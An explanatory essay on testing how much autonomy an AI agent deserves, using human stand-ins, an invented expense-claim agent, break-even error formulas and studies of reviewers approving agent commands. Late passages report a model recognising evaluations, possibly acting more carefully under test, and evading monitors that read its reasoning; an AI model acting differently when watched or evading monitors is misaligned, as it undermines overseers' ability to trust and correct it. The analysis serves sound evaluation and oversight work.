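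If people behave the same way with agents, a bookkeeper posing as software may get less freedom than one who works openly, even if both do the same thing. Staff might object when "the software" decides that a dinner counts as client entertainment, but thank a bookkeeper who makes the same decision. The hidden test would then make the interface look too pushy, and the open test would make it look more welcome than the finished product will be.

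These were stated preferences, though, and the blog post quotes Wiesenfeld and Nov's observation that many people already use agents that make decisions for them. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a meta-analysis that tries to reconcile conflicting results. It found that people prefer human advice when they must act on it, and that the preference fades when they judge the advice as bystanders. Asking staff to rate screenshots of the expense agent could therefore miss a preference for human advice that appears once their own money is at stake.

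A person's involvement can also make advice more persuasive without making people think it is better. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* describes a field experiment on investment advice in which involving a human adviser in an AI service helped mainly by giving the advice more emotional appeal. The manager can't remove such an effect by proving to staff that the software is as accurate as a bookkeeper. There is also no standard correction to apply, because researchers now dispute whether people are reluctant by default to use machines' decisions (*Beyond algorithm aversion*, 2025).

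### Telling people doesn't mean they believe it

*Questioning Wizard of Oz* (Nasir, Oppliger et al., 2022) tested belief more directly by varying what a robot said about who controlled it. Each of 29 adults teamed up with the robot to play Connect 4 against a computer. A hidden person always controlled the robot, using a program to choose the moves it suggested. Before the game, the robot told one group that a human was controlling it, told another that it was fully autonomous, and said nothing about this to the third.

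The robot gave the best available suggestions in the first round and second-best ones in the next, so that players would lose. In the second round, players whose robot claimed to be autonomous followed its advice less than those whose robot had said nothing. After the game, the robot asked players to prove that they were human. Players who had been told it was autonomous put more effort into their answers than those who had been told a human controlled it. Players' ratings of the robot's likeability and intelligence, and of their trust in it, didn't differ detectably.

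The players' answers about what they believed make these results hard to interpret.

| What the robot said | Thought it was autonomous | Thought a human controlled it | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fully autonomous" | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| "Controlled by a human" | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Nothing | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Only 3 of the 11 people who were told the truth, that a human was controlling the robot, believed it. Of the 9 who were told the lie, 4 thought a human was in control, which is a larger share. So the announcements may have affected behaviour in some way other than by changing what people believed, or the differences may be chance, given groups of about ten and many comparisons. Sorting people by what they believed rather than what they were told doesn't solve the problem, because someone who realises a robot's story is false may also be warier of its advice.

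Nasir and colleagues varied what people heard and kept the helper the same, while *An Exploratory Study on How AI Awareness Impacts Human-AI Design Collaboration* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did roughly the reverse. "AI awareness" here means that the AI has information about what the designer is doing, not that the designer knows about the AI. Twenty designers worked on an electric scooter and a pair of headphones with what they took to be an AI partner. In one condition, a hidden person checked what the designer was doing every 60 to 90 seconds and passed this on to the language model that wrote the replies. In the other, the model got only general prompts.

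Designers spoke to the aware partner more often (about 27 times, compared with 21) and more briefly (10 seconds at a time, compared with 14). They believed they were working with an AI in both conditions, so the information the AI had seems to have made a large difference to how they treated it. However, in the aware condition they also saw a camera picture of themselves, and the experimenter pointed out each condition's features beforehand. Some may have spoken more often because they knew the AI could see them.

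### Separating the performer from the label

The manager can separate these effects by varying both who really handles a claim and who the staff think is handling it. That takes four groups. In each, employees decide whether to check a claim before it goes to the finance department. The shares of claims they let through unchecked might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Who really handles the claim | Staff are told it is software | Staff are told it is a bookkeeper |
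|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 40% | 70% |
| Model | 30% | 50% |

Calling the performer a bookkeeper adds 30 points when a bookkeeper does the work and 20 points when the model does it. The bookkeeper's better work adds 20 points under the bookkeeper label but only 10 under the software label. This may be because staff who expect software to make mistakes are slow to notice when it doesn't.

It is more useful here to compare the bookkeeper and the model when both are introduced as software, because that is how the company will introduce the finished product. The difference would then be only 10 points. If a manager instead compared an openly introduced bookkeeper with a model introduced as software, the figures would be 70% and 30%, and the manager might conclude that staff trust the bookkeeper far more because the work is better.

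The share of claims that staff let through doesn't show whether they were right to do so. In the earlier invented example, dropping the check saved 11 minutes per claim when the bookkeeper did the work and lost 17 when the model did. If the unchecked claims are typical, the bookkeeper label raises the average saving from 4.4 minutes to 7.7 when a bookkeeper is at work, and raises the average loss from 5.1 minutes to 8.5 when the model is. A manager who measured only willingness to delegate would count both changes as improvements.

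Three groups may be enough. The group in which a model poses as a colleague is the hardest to justify, and without it the manager can still see how the label affects trust in the bookkeeper and how the two performers compare as "software". The manager can't, however, check whether the label works the same way for the model. In every group, someone should ask the staff at the end who they thought was handling their claims. If most of the people told "software" had guessed a bookkeeper, a small difference between the labels would mean very little.

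### When the wizard is the problem

A person playing a machine is also less consistent than a machine, partly because wizards get better with practice. Suppose the bookkeeper takes 12 minutes over the first claims and 8 by the end of the week. If the claims that need approval all come first and the unsupervised ones last, dropping the approval step will appear to save 4 minutes a claim. Tiredness could produce the opposite error if the unsupervised claims came at the end of a long day. Cheng and colleagues had their two wizards practise four full sessions of each condition, and had every designer work in both conditions, partly because they expected the wizards' skill to change. Varying the order from person to person keeps practice from favouring one condition.

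The stand-in's delay is harder to remove. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a robot arm people control with their eyes reacted one to five seconds after a participant chose an object. That delay included the reaction time of the wizard, the person standing in for the system. Users may read meaning into such variation, for example by assuming that a slow reply means a hard question. Holding every reply until a fixed time has passed would hide the variation but make the system seem slower than it needs to be.

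Wizards also step out of role, often without noticing. The bookkeeper behind the expense chat might type "sorry, just back from lunch", which immediately reveals that a person is answering. It is less obvious when a wizard knows something the software wouldn't, and this distorts the results more. In the robot-arm study, the wizard knew the order of each participant's tasks in advance. That makes it much easier to tell a deliberate look at a cup from a passing glance, which is one of the main difficulties for a real eye-controlled robot. The smooth performance is therefore weak evidence that software could recognise what people want.

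A strict script keeps a wizard in role, but it works only with cooperative users, and a finished agent will have to deal with people who ignore the plan. Cheng and colleagues left out the data from three designers who hadn't followed the planned steps. One had kept asking the AI for new versions of the product's appearance, which made it hard for the wizard to write prompts from the script.

The roboticist Laurel Riek published guidelines in 2012 for reporting Wizard-of-Oz studies, and Fischer-Janzen and colleagues used them to describe theirs. Their main entries cover:

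- the robot, including what it could do and how autonomous it was
- the users, including their number, background and instructions, and whether the simulation convinced them
- the wizard, including who it was, whether that person knew the hypothesis, what the wizard had to recognise and do, and how often the wizard made mistakes
- the setting, the scenario, any changes to the design along the way, and the study's limitations

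The entries show several reasons for caution. The wizard was one of the experimenters and knew the hypothesis. The wizard made one error, and the team discarded that session and repeated it with someone new. The 24 people who tried the robot had no motor impairments, although the team was designing it for people with severe ones. People with severe impairments only watched a video as part of a separate online survey, where they made up 14 of the 34 respondents. Of all 34, 17 thought that they, or the person they cared for, could use the system, three thought not, and the rest gave no clear answer.

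Riek wrote the guidelines for robot studies, so a study of an expense agent would also need to state which files the wizard could open, whether a language model drafted any of the messages, and which actions the wizard could take without asking.

### Is it acceptable to deceive people?

Participants in Wizard-of-Oz studies often learn only at the end, if at all, that a person was operating the system, which Nasir and colleagues describe as a long-standing ethical criticism of the method. Researchers defend the secrecy by arguing that people would behave differently if they knew. When designing their experiment, Nasir and colleagues could find no study that had tested this by telling participants at the start. They suggest that in some settings the wizard may not need to hide. Their results leave that possibility open, but an experiment with 29 people could easily miss an effect large enough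 to matter.

The deception is more serious at work than in a laboratory. The designers in Cheng and colleagues' study had signed up for an experiment and went home after two hours. An employee who uploads a receipt to an expense agent hasn't volunteered and may not feel free to refuse. The receipt may show a visit to a clinic or a dinner with a rival company's recruiter. Some people would let software read that but not a colleague in finance, and an apology afterwards doesn't undo the disclosure.

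The manager could tell everyone in advance that a person may read and handle some claims during the trial, without saying which ones. Staff who object could keep using the form. Every group would get the same notice, so it wouldn't explain a difference between them, but it might make everyone more careful than they would be with a finished product. Hiring a bookkeeper from outside the company would at least keep the receipts away from colleagues. The bookkeeper also wouldn't recognise the clients' names, which would bring the test closer to what the software could do.

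## How much autonomy does a comparison with people justify?

Whether an agent should work unsupervised depends on how often it makes mistakes, how much harm an unnoticed mistake would do, and how many mistakes the user would catch by checking. Users may catch very few. In a 2026 experiment, people approving a programming agent's commands stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. Matching a person's performance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to be worth leaving unsupervised. Comparing the agent with a skilled person helps show whether its mistakes come from the model or the task, but a few hundred jobs are too few to reveal much about rare disasters.

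### Acting, asking and doing nothing

Horvitz argued in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) that software should act on its own only when the expected benefit to the user is greater than that of the alternatives, including asking. His example was LookOut, a program in Microsoft Outlook that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

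Horvitz gives each option one value for when the user wants the help and another for when the user doesn't, on a scale from 0 to 1. These values are invented:

| What the program does | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 1 |
| Asks | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Fills in the appointment | 1 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8p on average, asking is worth 0.6 + 0.2p, and acting is worth p. The program should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.4, ask when it is between 0.4 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75.

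The limits change with the circumstances. An unwanted appointment is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so the program should need more confidence before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, so it should then act with less confidence. LookOut could also do less when its confidence was low. For example, if it couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week instead of guessing an hour.

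With LookOut, the uncertainty was about what the user wanted. With the expense agent, it is clear that the employee wants to file a claim, but the agent may file it wrongly. The same comparison of average results applies, with the agent's error rate in place of the uncertainty about the user's wishes.

### The break-even error rate

Let q be the agent's error rate and s the time the user spends on each approval. Let d be the share of errors that approval catches, k the cost of a caught error and L the cost of an uncaught one. With approval, a job costs the user an average of

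s + q(dk + (1 − d)L).

Without approval, it costs qL. (The time spent instructing the agent is the same either way, so it drops out.) Subtracting q(1 − d)L from both sides shows that acting alone is better when qdL is less than s + qdk, or

q < s / (d(L − k)).

In the invented expense claim example, approval takes 15 minutes, a caught error takes 20 minutes to resolve, and an uncaught one takes 100. If approval catches every error, skipping it saves time on average when the error rate is below 15/80, or 18.75%. If approval catches half the errors, that limit rises to 37.5%. The bookkeeper's 5% error rate is well below both limits, and the model's 40% is above both.

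The formula doesn't include how well a person would do the job. If a model makes errors in 15% of claims, three times as many as the bookkeeper, the employee should still let it act alone, because a claim then takes 20 minutes instead of 23. But when the bookkeeper's error rate is above the limit, as it is when employees don't say who came to dinner, a model that does as well as the bookkeeper should keep asking for approval.

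Relying on an average error rate can also miss a better arrangement. Suppose half the claims are for taxis and half are for dinners, and the model makes errors in 5% of the taxi claims and 35% of the dinner claims. The average error rate is 20%, just above the limit, so approving everything is slightly better for the employee, at 24 minutes a claim, than approving nothing, at 25. Approving only the dinners cuts the average time to 18.5 minutes a claim. Horvitz's program likewise decided separately for each email.

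### When the reviewer misses most of the errors

Poor review raises the limit because the employee spends the same 15 minutes but catches fewer errors. A careless reading of the formula would let a company justify an agent's autonomy by choosing inattentive reviewers.

Suppose the model gets 30% of claims wrong and the employee catches half the errors. A claim takes 38 minutes with approval and 35 without, so dropping the approval step saves 3 minutes. If the employee caught every error, a claim with approval would take 26 minutes, 12 fewer than when the employee catches half. Careful review would still be better than no approval step if it took 20 minutes instead of 15. The company should therefore try to improve the review before deciding to drop it.

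Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Each tester worked on a programming task with Claude Code, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through, the experimenters changed the text of one request to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

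If employees caught 13.6% of the errors in expense claims, the limit would be an error rate of 138%, so the approval step wouldn't be worth 15 minutes even for an agent that got every claim wrong. But a programmer approves a command in seconds, and the testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual.

It might help if agents asked for approval less often, but about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run a command. This suggests that people read the plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more errors in plans than in commands, because they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

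A company could also have software review each action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's automated check works this way and blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Testers refused only six that the check would have allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share caught by about half a percentage point. In sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was also less common with the automated check (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). That comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose which mode to work in and may have used the two modes for different jobs.

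These results come from the company that sells the check, which tested it on obvious dangers. Recognising a command that deletes a database is a different skill from noticing that a client dinner is under the wrong heading. The Remote Labor Index's automated judge was much more lenient than its human judges. The expense manager would have to measure how many wrong claims an automated check catches before relying on it.

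### How much autonomy do users grant?

Many users of Claude Code have already stopped approving each action. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, almost half the active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a permission prompt.

Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance, but they haven't necessarily stopped supervising, since they step in more often while the agent is working. In its earlier study of agents in use, Anthropic found that people interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns when they were new to it and about 9% when they were experienced. (A turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages.) Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give it harder tasks, which go wrong more often.

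Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That is encouraging, but we can't tell from the study whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, while even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that these figures aren't directly comparable, and the case for dropping approvals is weaker still. A 50% success rate is far too low for the invented expense claim, so users may be right to watch tasks near that horizon closely.

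Figures from Anthropic's staff are more persuasive. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while they went from stepping in 5.4 times per session to 3.3. But the models and the product were also improving, so the figures don't show that earlier users should have stepped in less.

Nearly all of this concerns programming, where people can run the code to see whether it works. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that the automated check would soon become the default in most of its Claude apps for several subscription types. Users who let an agent write to customers or file documents won't always have such an easy way to find its mistakes.

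### Finding the least help an agent needs

Usage figures show what people allow, and a test is needed to find out what an agent can manage. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a user stands by while the agent works through a set of tasks. The user can be a person or another AI. The evaluators first choose a threshold T, such as 95% of tasks completed correctly, and then proceed as follows:

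1. The agent does the tasks with no help. If it reaches T, it qualifies for level 5, where the user only observes.
2. If it falls short, it does them again and the user may approve or reject its actions, as at level 4. If that isn't enough, the user also gives advice and preferences, as at level 3, and so on down. The user keeps a record of all the help given.
3. Once the agent reaches T, the evaluators use the record to decide which of the five levels describes the user's part.

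The invented expense agent might do like this:

| Round | What the user may do | Claims right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 60% |
| 2 | Approve or reject | 88% |
| 3 | Also answer questions about the trip | 96% |

This agent belongs at level 3 if the threshold is 95% and at level 4 if it is 85%, so the evaluators need a reason for the threshold they choose. They could base it on the break-even error rate. The result also depends on the user. If the person standing by in round 2 approved everything, the agent would still get 60% right and would appear to need more help than it does.

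Testing an agent at all five levels is expensive, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level where the evaluators expect it to succeed, then giving it less help if it succeeds and more if it fails.

Putting the bookkeeper through the same rounds would show whether a better model might manage with less help. If the bookkeeper also needed round 3 to reach 95%, a better model probably would too.

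The results could support an autonomy certificate, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Under this proposal, a developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent never acts above a certain level. The body, which might be a government institute or a non-profit such as METR, checks the argument with private tests. It then issues the certificate or asks for changes. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

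A certificate would cover one set of tools and one environment. If the company later let the expense agent pay claims as well as submit them, the developer would have to apply again. Reapplying could become a burden if an agent is updated every few weeks, though Feng and colleagues would allow a quicker procedure for minor changes.

A certificate for level 4 would show that the expense agent waits for approval, but not that anyone reads the claim before approving it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval carries similar risks to one that can do so without approval.

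### Autonomy curves

Autonomy can also depend on how complex the task is. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) uses records of agents' actions on existing benchmarks to estimate how complex a task agents can finish reliably.

Software grouped the clicks and keystrokes in each record into meaningful steps, such as adjusting the fonts on a slide, and grouped those steps into larger tasks. The complexity of a task, k, is the number of its smallest meaningful steps. Plotting the share of tasks that succeed, SR(k), against k gives an autonomy curve. For a required success rate H, the agent's autonomy is

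max {k : SR(k) ≥ H},

the largest number of steps at which it still succeeds often enough. Wang and colleagues call this autonomy, though it is closer to capability.

In their example, a user wants an agent to program a reinforcement-learning algorithm and requires an 80% chance of success. The curve for this kind of work is below 80% at the task's complexity, so their system advises splitting the job and giving the agent smaller pieces, such as the loop that collects the algorithm's experience.

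Splitting a job helps only if someone checks the pieces. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each of five pieces right, independently of the others, it will get all five right only 59% of the time. To improve on that, the user has to find the faulty piece before the agent builds on it, so the higher success rate comes partly from giving the agent less autonomy over the whole job.

Wang and colleagues count steps because human completion times depend on people's skill as well as on the task. Their count has some support, because when they had a language model compare pairs of tasks, it judged the one with more steps more complex in 82.6% of cases. But the number of steps doesn't measure how much damage a mistake would do, since deleting a customer database takes fewer steps than formatting a presentation.

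The definition also assumes that success falls steadily as tasks get longer. If an agent succeeded at 85% of three-step tasks, 70% of four-step tasks and 82% of five-step tasks, the formula would put its autonomy at five steps for an 80% threshold, but a cautious user would stop at three. Outside computing, business and office work, the records contain few tasks with more than six steps, so the curves are of little use for judging longer tasks there.

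### A combined test

No established protocol combines these methods with a human stand-in. The design below combines them, but there is more evidence for its individual parts than for the combination.

The manager runs the bookkeeper and the model behind the same chat window at three levels of autonomy. At one level the performer asks questions and waits for approval, at another it only waits for approval, and at the third it files the claim alone. The manager introduces both performers as software, gives them the same information and assigns claims to them at random. Another group of employees fills in the form by hand. (At the two lowest levels, employees do much of the work themselves, so the manager can leave those out.)

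For each claim, the manager records three things:

- the employee's time, including instructions, answers, approval and corrections
- quality, meaning whether a second bookkeeper, who doesn't know who prepared the claim, would accept it without correction
- harm, meaning what each error would have cost if nobody had noticed it, with severe errors listed separately

The second bookkeeper checks unsupervised claims before the company pays them, so the trial does little damage. The manager therefore has to use past cases to estimate the cost of an uncaught error. Adding a few deliberate errors to the claims that employees approve would show what share they catch.

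| Result | What the manager might do |
|---|---|
| The model's error rate is clearly below the limit, employees save time, and the worst possible loss is bearable | Raise autonomy |
| The error rate could be on either side of the limit | Hold it and test more claims |
| Even the bookkeeper does worse when acting alone | Hold it and change the interface |
| Employees miss most of the deliberate errors | Hold it and improve the review |
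| A model already acting alone is clearly above the limit, or makes a severe error that approval would have caught | Lower autonomy |

With 200 claims for each combination of performer and level, an observed error rate of 10% has a margin of about 4 points. The whole range is below the 18.75% limit, which supports raising autonomy if approval would have caught every error. An observed rate of 15% has a margin of about 5 points, so the true rate could be above the limit, and the manager should wait before raising autonomy.

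This design needs 1,200 claims through the chat window and 200 by hand. If preparing or checking a claim takes a bookkeeper ten minutes, the bookkeeper behind the window needs 100 hours and the one checking claims needs 233. At an assumed $50 an hour, their time costs about $17,000, in addition to the cost of building the trial and running the model.

Suppose the trial shows that a model with a 10% error rate can act alone, saving employees 7 minutes per claim. If their time is worth as much as the bookkeepers', the company recovers those 333 hours after about 2,900 claims. That would take less than a year for a company with 300 claims a month, but 12 years for one with 20, which should choose a less expensive test. It could test only the model, at the level of autonomy it expects to use, and bring in a bookkeeper only if the results were poor.

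More specialised work would cost far more. Jaffe and Sherburn spent an average of $9,123 per expert attempt, and at that rate the 600 expert attempts in this design would cost about $5.5 million.

### Is matching a person enough?

A common argument for autonomy is that if a company lets a person do a job unsupervised, it should let an equally good agent do it too. This is convincing for some jobs, such as making Epoch AI's partly automated charts, because a bad chart is easy to notice and redo. The argument is weaker when the agent and the person make the same number of errors but of different kinds.

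Rare, severe errors are hard to compare because estimating their rates takes many test claims. An agent that handles 300 claims without a severe error could still have a true rate of about 1%, since an agent with that rate would have a clean record in 300 independent claims about 5% of the time (0.99^300 is about 0.05). The test therefore rules out only rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 claims without a severe error, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

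Suppose one claim in 1,000 leads to an investigation that takes 20,000 minutes of work, or about eight weeks. This adds an average of 20 minutes to every claim, more than the 15 minutes that approval takes. Yet a trial of 300 claims would have a 74% chance of missing the problem. For a comparison, the bookkeeper would have to process about as many claims as the agent, and 3,000 claims at ten minutes each would take 500 hours.

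The claims must also differ from one another. Running ten claims 30 times each produces 300 results, but it can't reveal a fault that appears only in other kinds of claims.

Copies of one model may all make the same mistake. A company that handles 1,000 claims a month with an average error rate of 1% will have about ten errors a month if the errors are independent, and its finance department can correct those. If the model instead makes no errors except for a 1% chance each month of misreading a new tax rule on every claim, the average is still ten, but most months will have no errors and about one month in a hundred will have 1,000. Several bookkeepers are less likely to all misread the rule in the same way, although a mistake in their training manual could mislead them all.

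Responsibility also differs between people and models. A bookkeeper can explain a decision and, unlike a model, can lose their job over a dishonest one, which is a reason to be careful even when nobody is checking. Feng and colleagues recommend low autonomy for some high-stakes work partly because it can be unclear who is accountable when the user isn't involved. The company can make a manager answer for the agent, but a manager who has seen none of the 1,000 claims they are responsible for isn't in the same position as the bookkeeper who prepared them.

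A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. If the model is more careful during tests it recognises, its error rate will be lower in those tests than at work. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), about an earlier model, warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. People also behave better when someone is watching, so a human baseline may be too flattering as well. But the two effects may differ in size, so we can't assume they cancel out.

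### Making mistakes cheaper

These objections don't mean that every agent needs approval for every action. A company can reduce the harm a mistake would cause instead of trying to prove that the agent won't make one.

Suppose the finance department holds each claim for a day and sends the employee a summary, so that an error the employee would otherwise have found weeks later takes 50 minutes to deal with instead of 100. If the alternative is careful approval, the break-even error rate rises from 18.75% to 50%. The original model, which makes errors in 40% of claims, could then act alone, because each claim would take 25 minutes on average, compared with 28 with approval. Careless review also raises the break-even rate, but only by making approval less useful. Holding the claims leaves the employee better off because it reduces the time lost to errors when the model acts alone.

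Limiting what the agent can access helps with severe errors, which testing is least able to rule out. The company might let the agent submit claims only up to $200 and deny it access to the payment system. It would also need a limit on the daily total, because a cap on each claim doesn't prevent 1,000 wrong claims on the same day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that isolating an agent's tools in this way is safe, but that each new ability needs configuring.

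Most of what agents do seems to be reversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though a model made these judgements from limited context. If irreversible actions were spread at random at that rate, more than half of all jobs with 100 actions would contain at least one. It makes sense to require approval only for irreversible actions, provided that the agent can recognise them.

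Monitoring can continue after the trial. If a bookkeeper checks a random tenth of the claims and a new tax rule makes every foreign claim wrong, they will find the problem after ten foreign claims on average, and within 29 with 95% probability. A mistake repeated across many claims is dangerous because it spreads quickly, but the repetition also makes it easier to find than an occasional mistake. Monitoring is much less useful against a single disastrous claim, since nine out of ten claims go unchecked.

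Checking real claims also gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. The check should compare the finished claim with the receipts rather than rely on the model's account of its reasoning, because the GPT-6.2 card reports that Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

The company can decide in advance what will make it reduce the agent's autonomy. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking the user for approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress. The expense agent could do the same after two rejected claims in a week.

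### Should the test be of the agent or the team?

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object to the usual comparison between an AI working alone and a person working alone. They argue that it encourages developers to build replacements for people and neglects abilities such as asking good questions and admitting uncertainty. They want evaluators to measure how much more people achieve with an AI than without it.

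The break-even formula supports part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Testing the agent alone can measure only one quantity in the formula, the agent's error rate. How long approval takes, how many errors reviewers catch and what errors cost all depend on the people who work with the agent. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and others in which making an AI more accurate on its own could make the team perform worse, because people found the more complex model harder to predict. Under the formula, an agent that made fewer errors could likewise give a worse result if reviewers caught a much smaller share of them.

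Their claim that benchmarks steer developers towards replacing workers is harder to assess. Developers also respond to what customers will pay for, and a company that wants to cut its wage bill will look for agents that work alone whatever the benchmarks measure. A manager also can't learn from a team score what happens when the person goes home. Kulveit and colleagues accept that tests of the AI alone are still necessary, and give self-driving cars as an example.

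They concede that tests with people are slow, expensive and variable, so they suggest cheap tests of the AI alone for early screening, simulated users for improving the design, and real participants for systems close to release. Simulated users probably don't get tired or biased the way real people do. That would be a serious fault in a test of approvals, because the paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more requests.

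Kulveit and colleagues also outline a first experiment, in which programmers fix real bugs in open-source software under four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. The measures would include how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI, and how well they worked without it before and after. The last measure matters for autonomy because employees who stop preparing claims may gradually get worse at spotting wrong ones, and a month-long trial would probably miss the decline.

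If the teams did badly, this experiment couldn't show whether the AI was too weak or the way of working was poor. A fifth condition, with a skilled programmer secretly taking the AI's place, would help separate the two.
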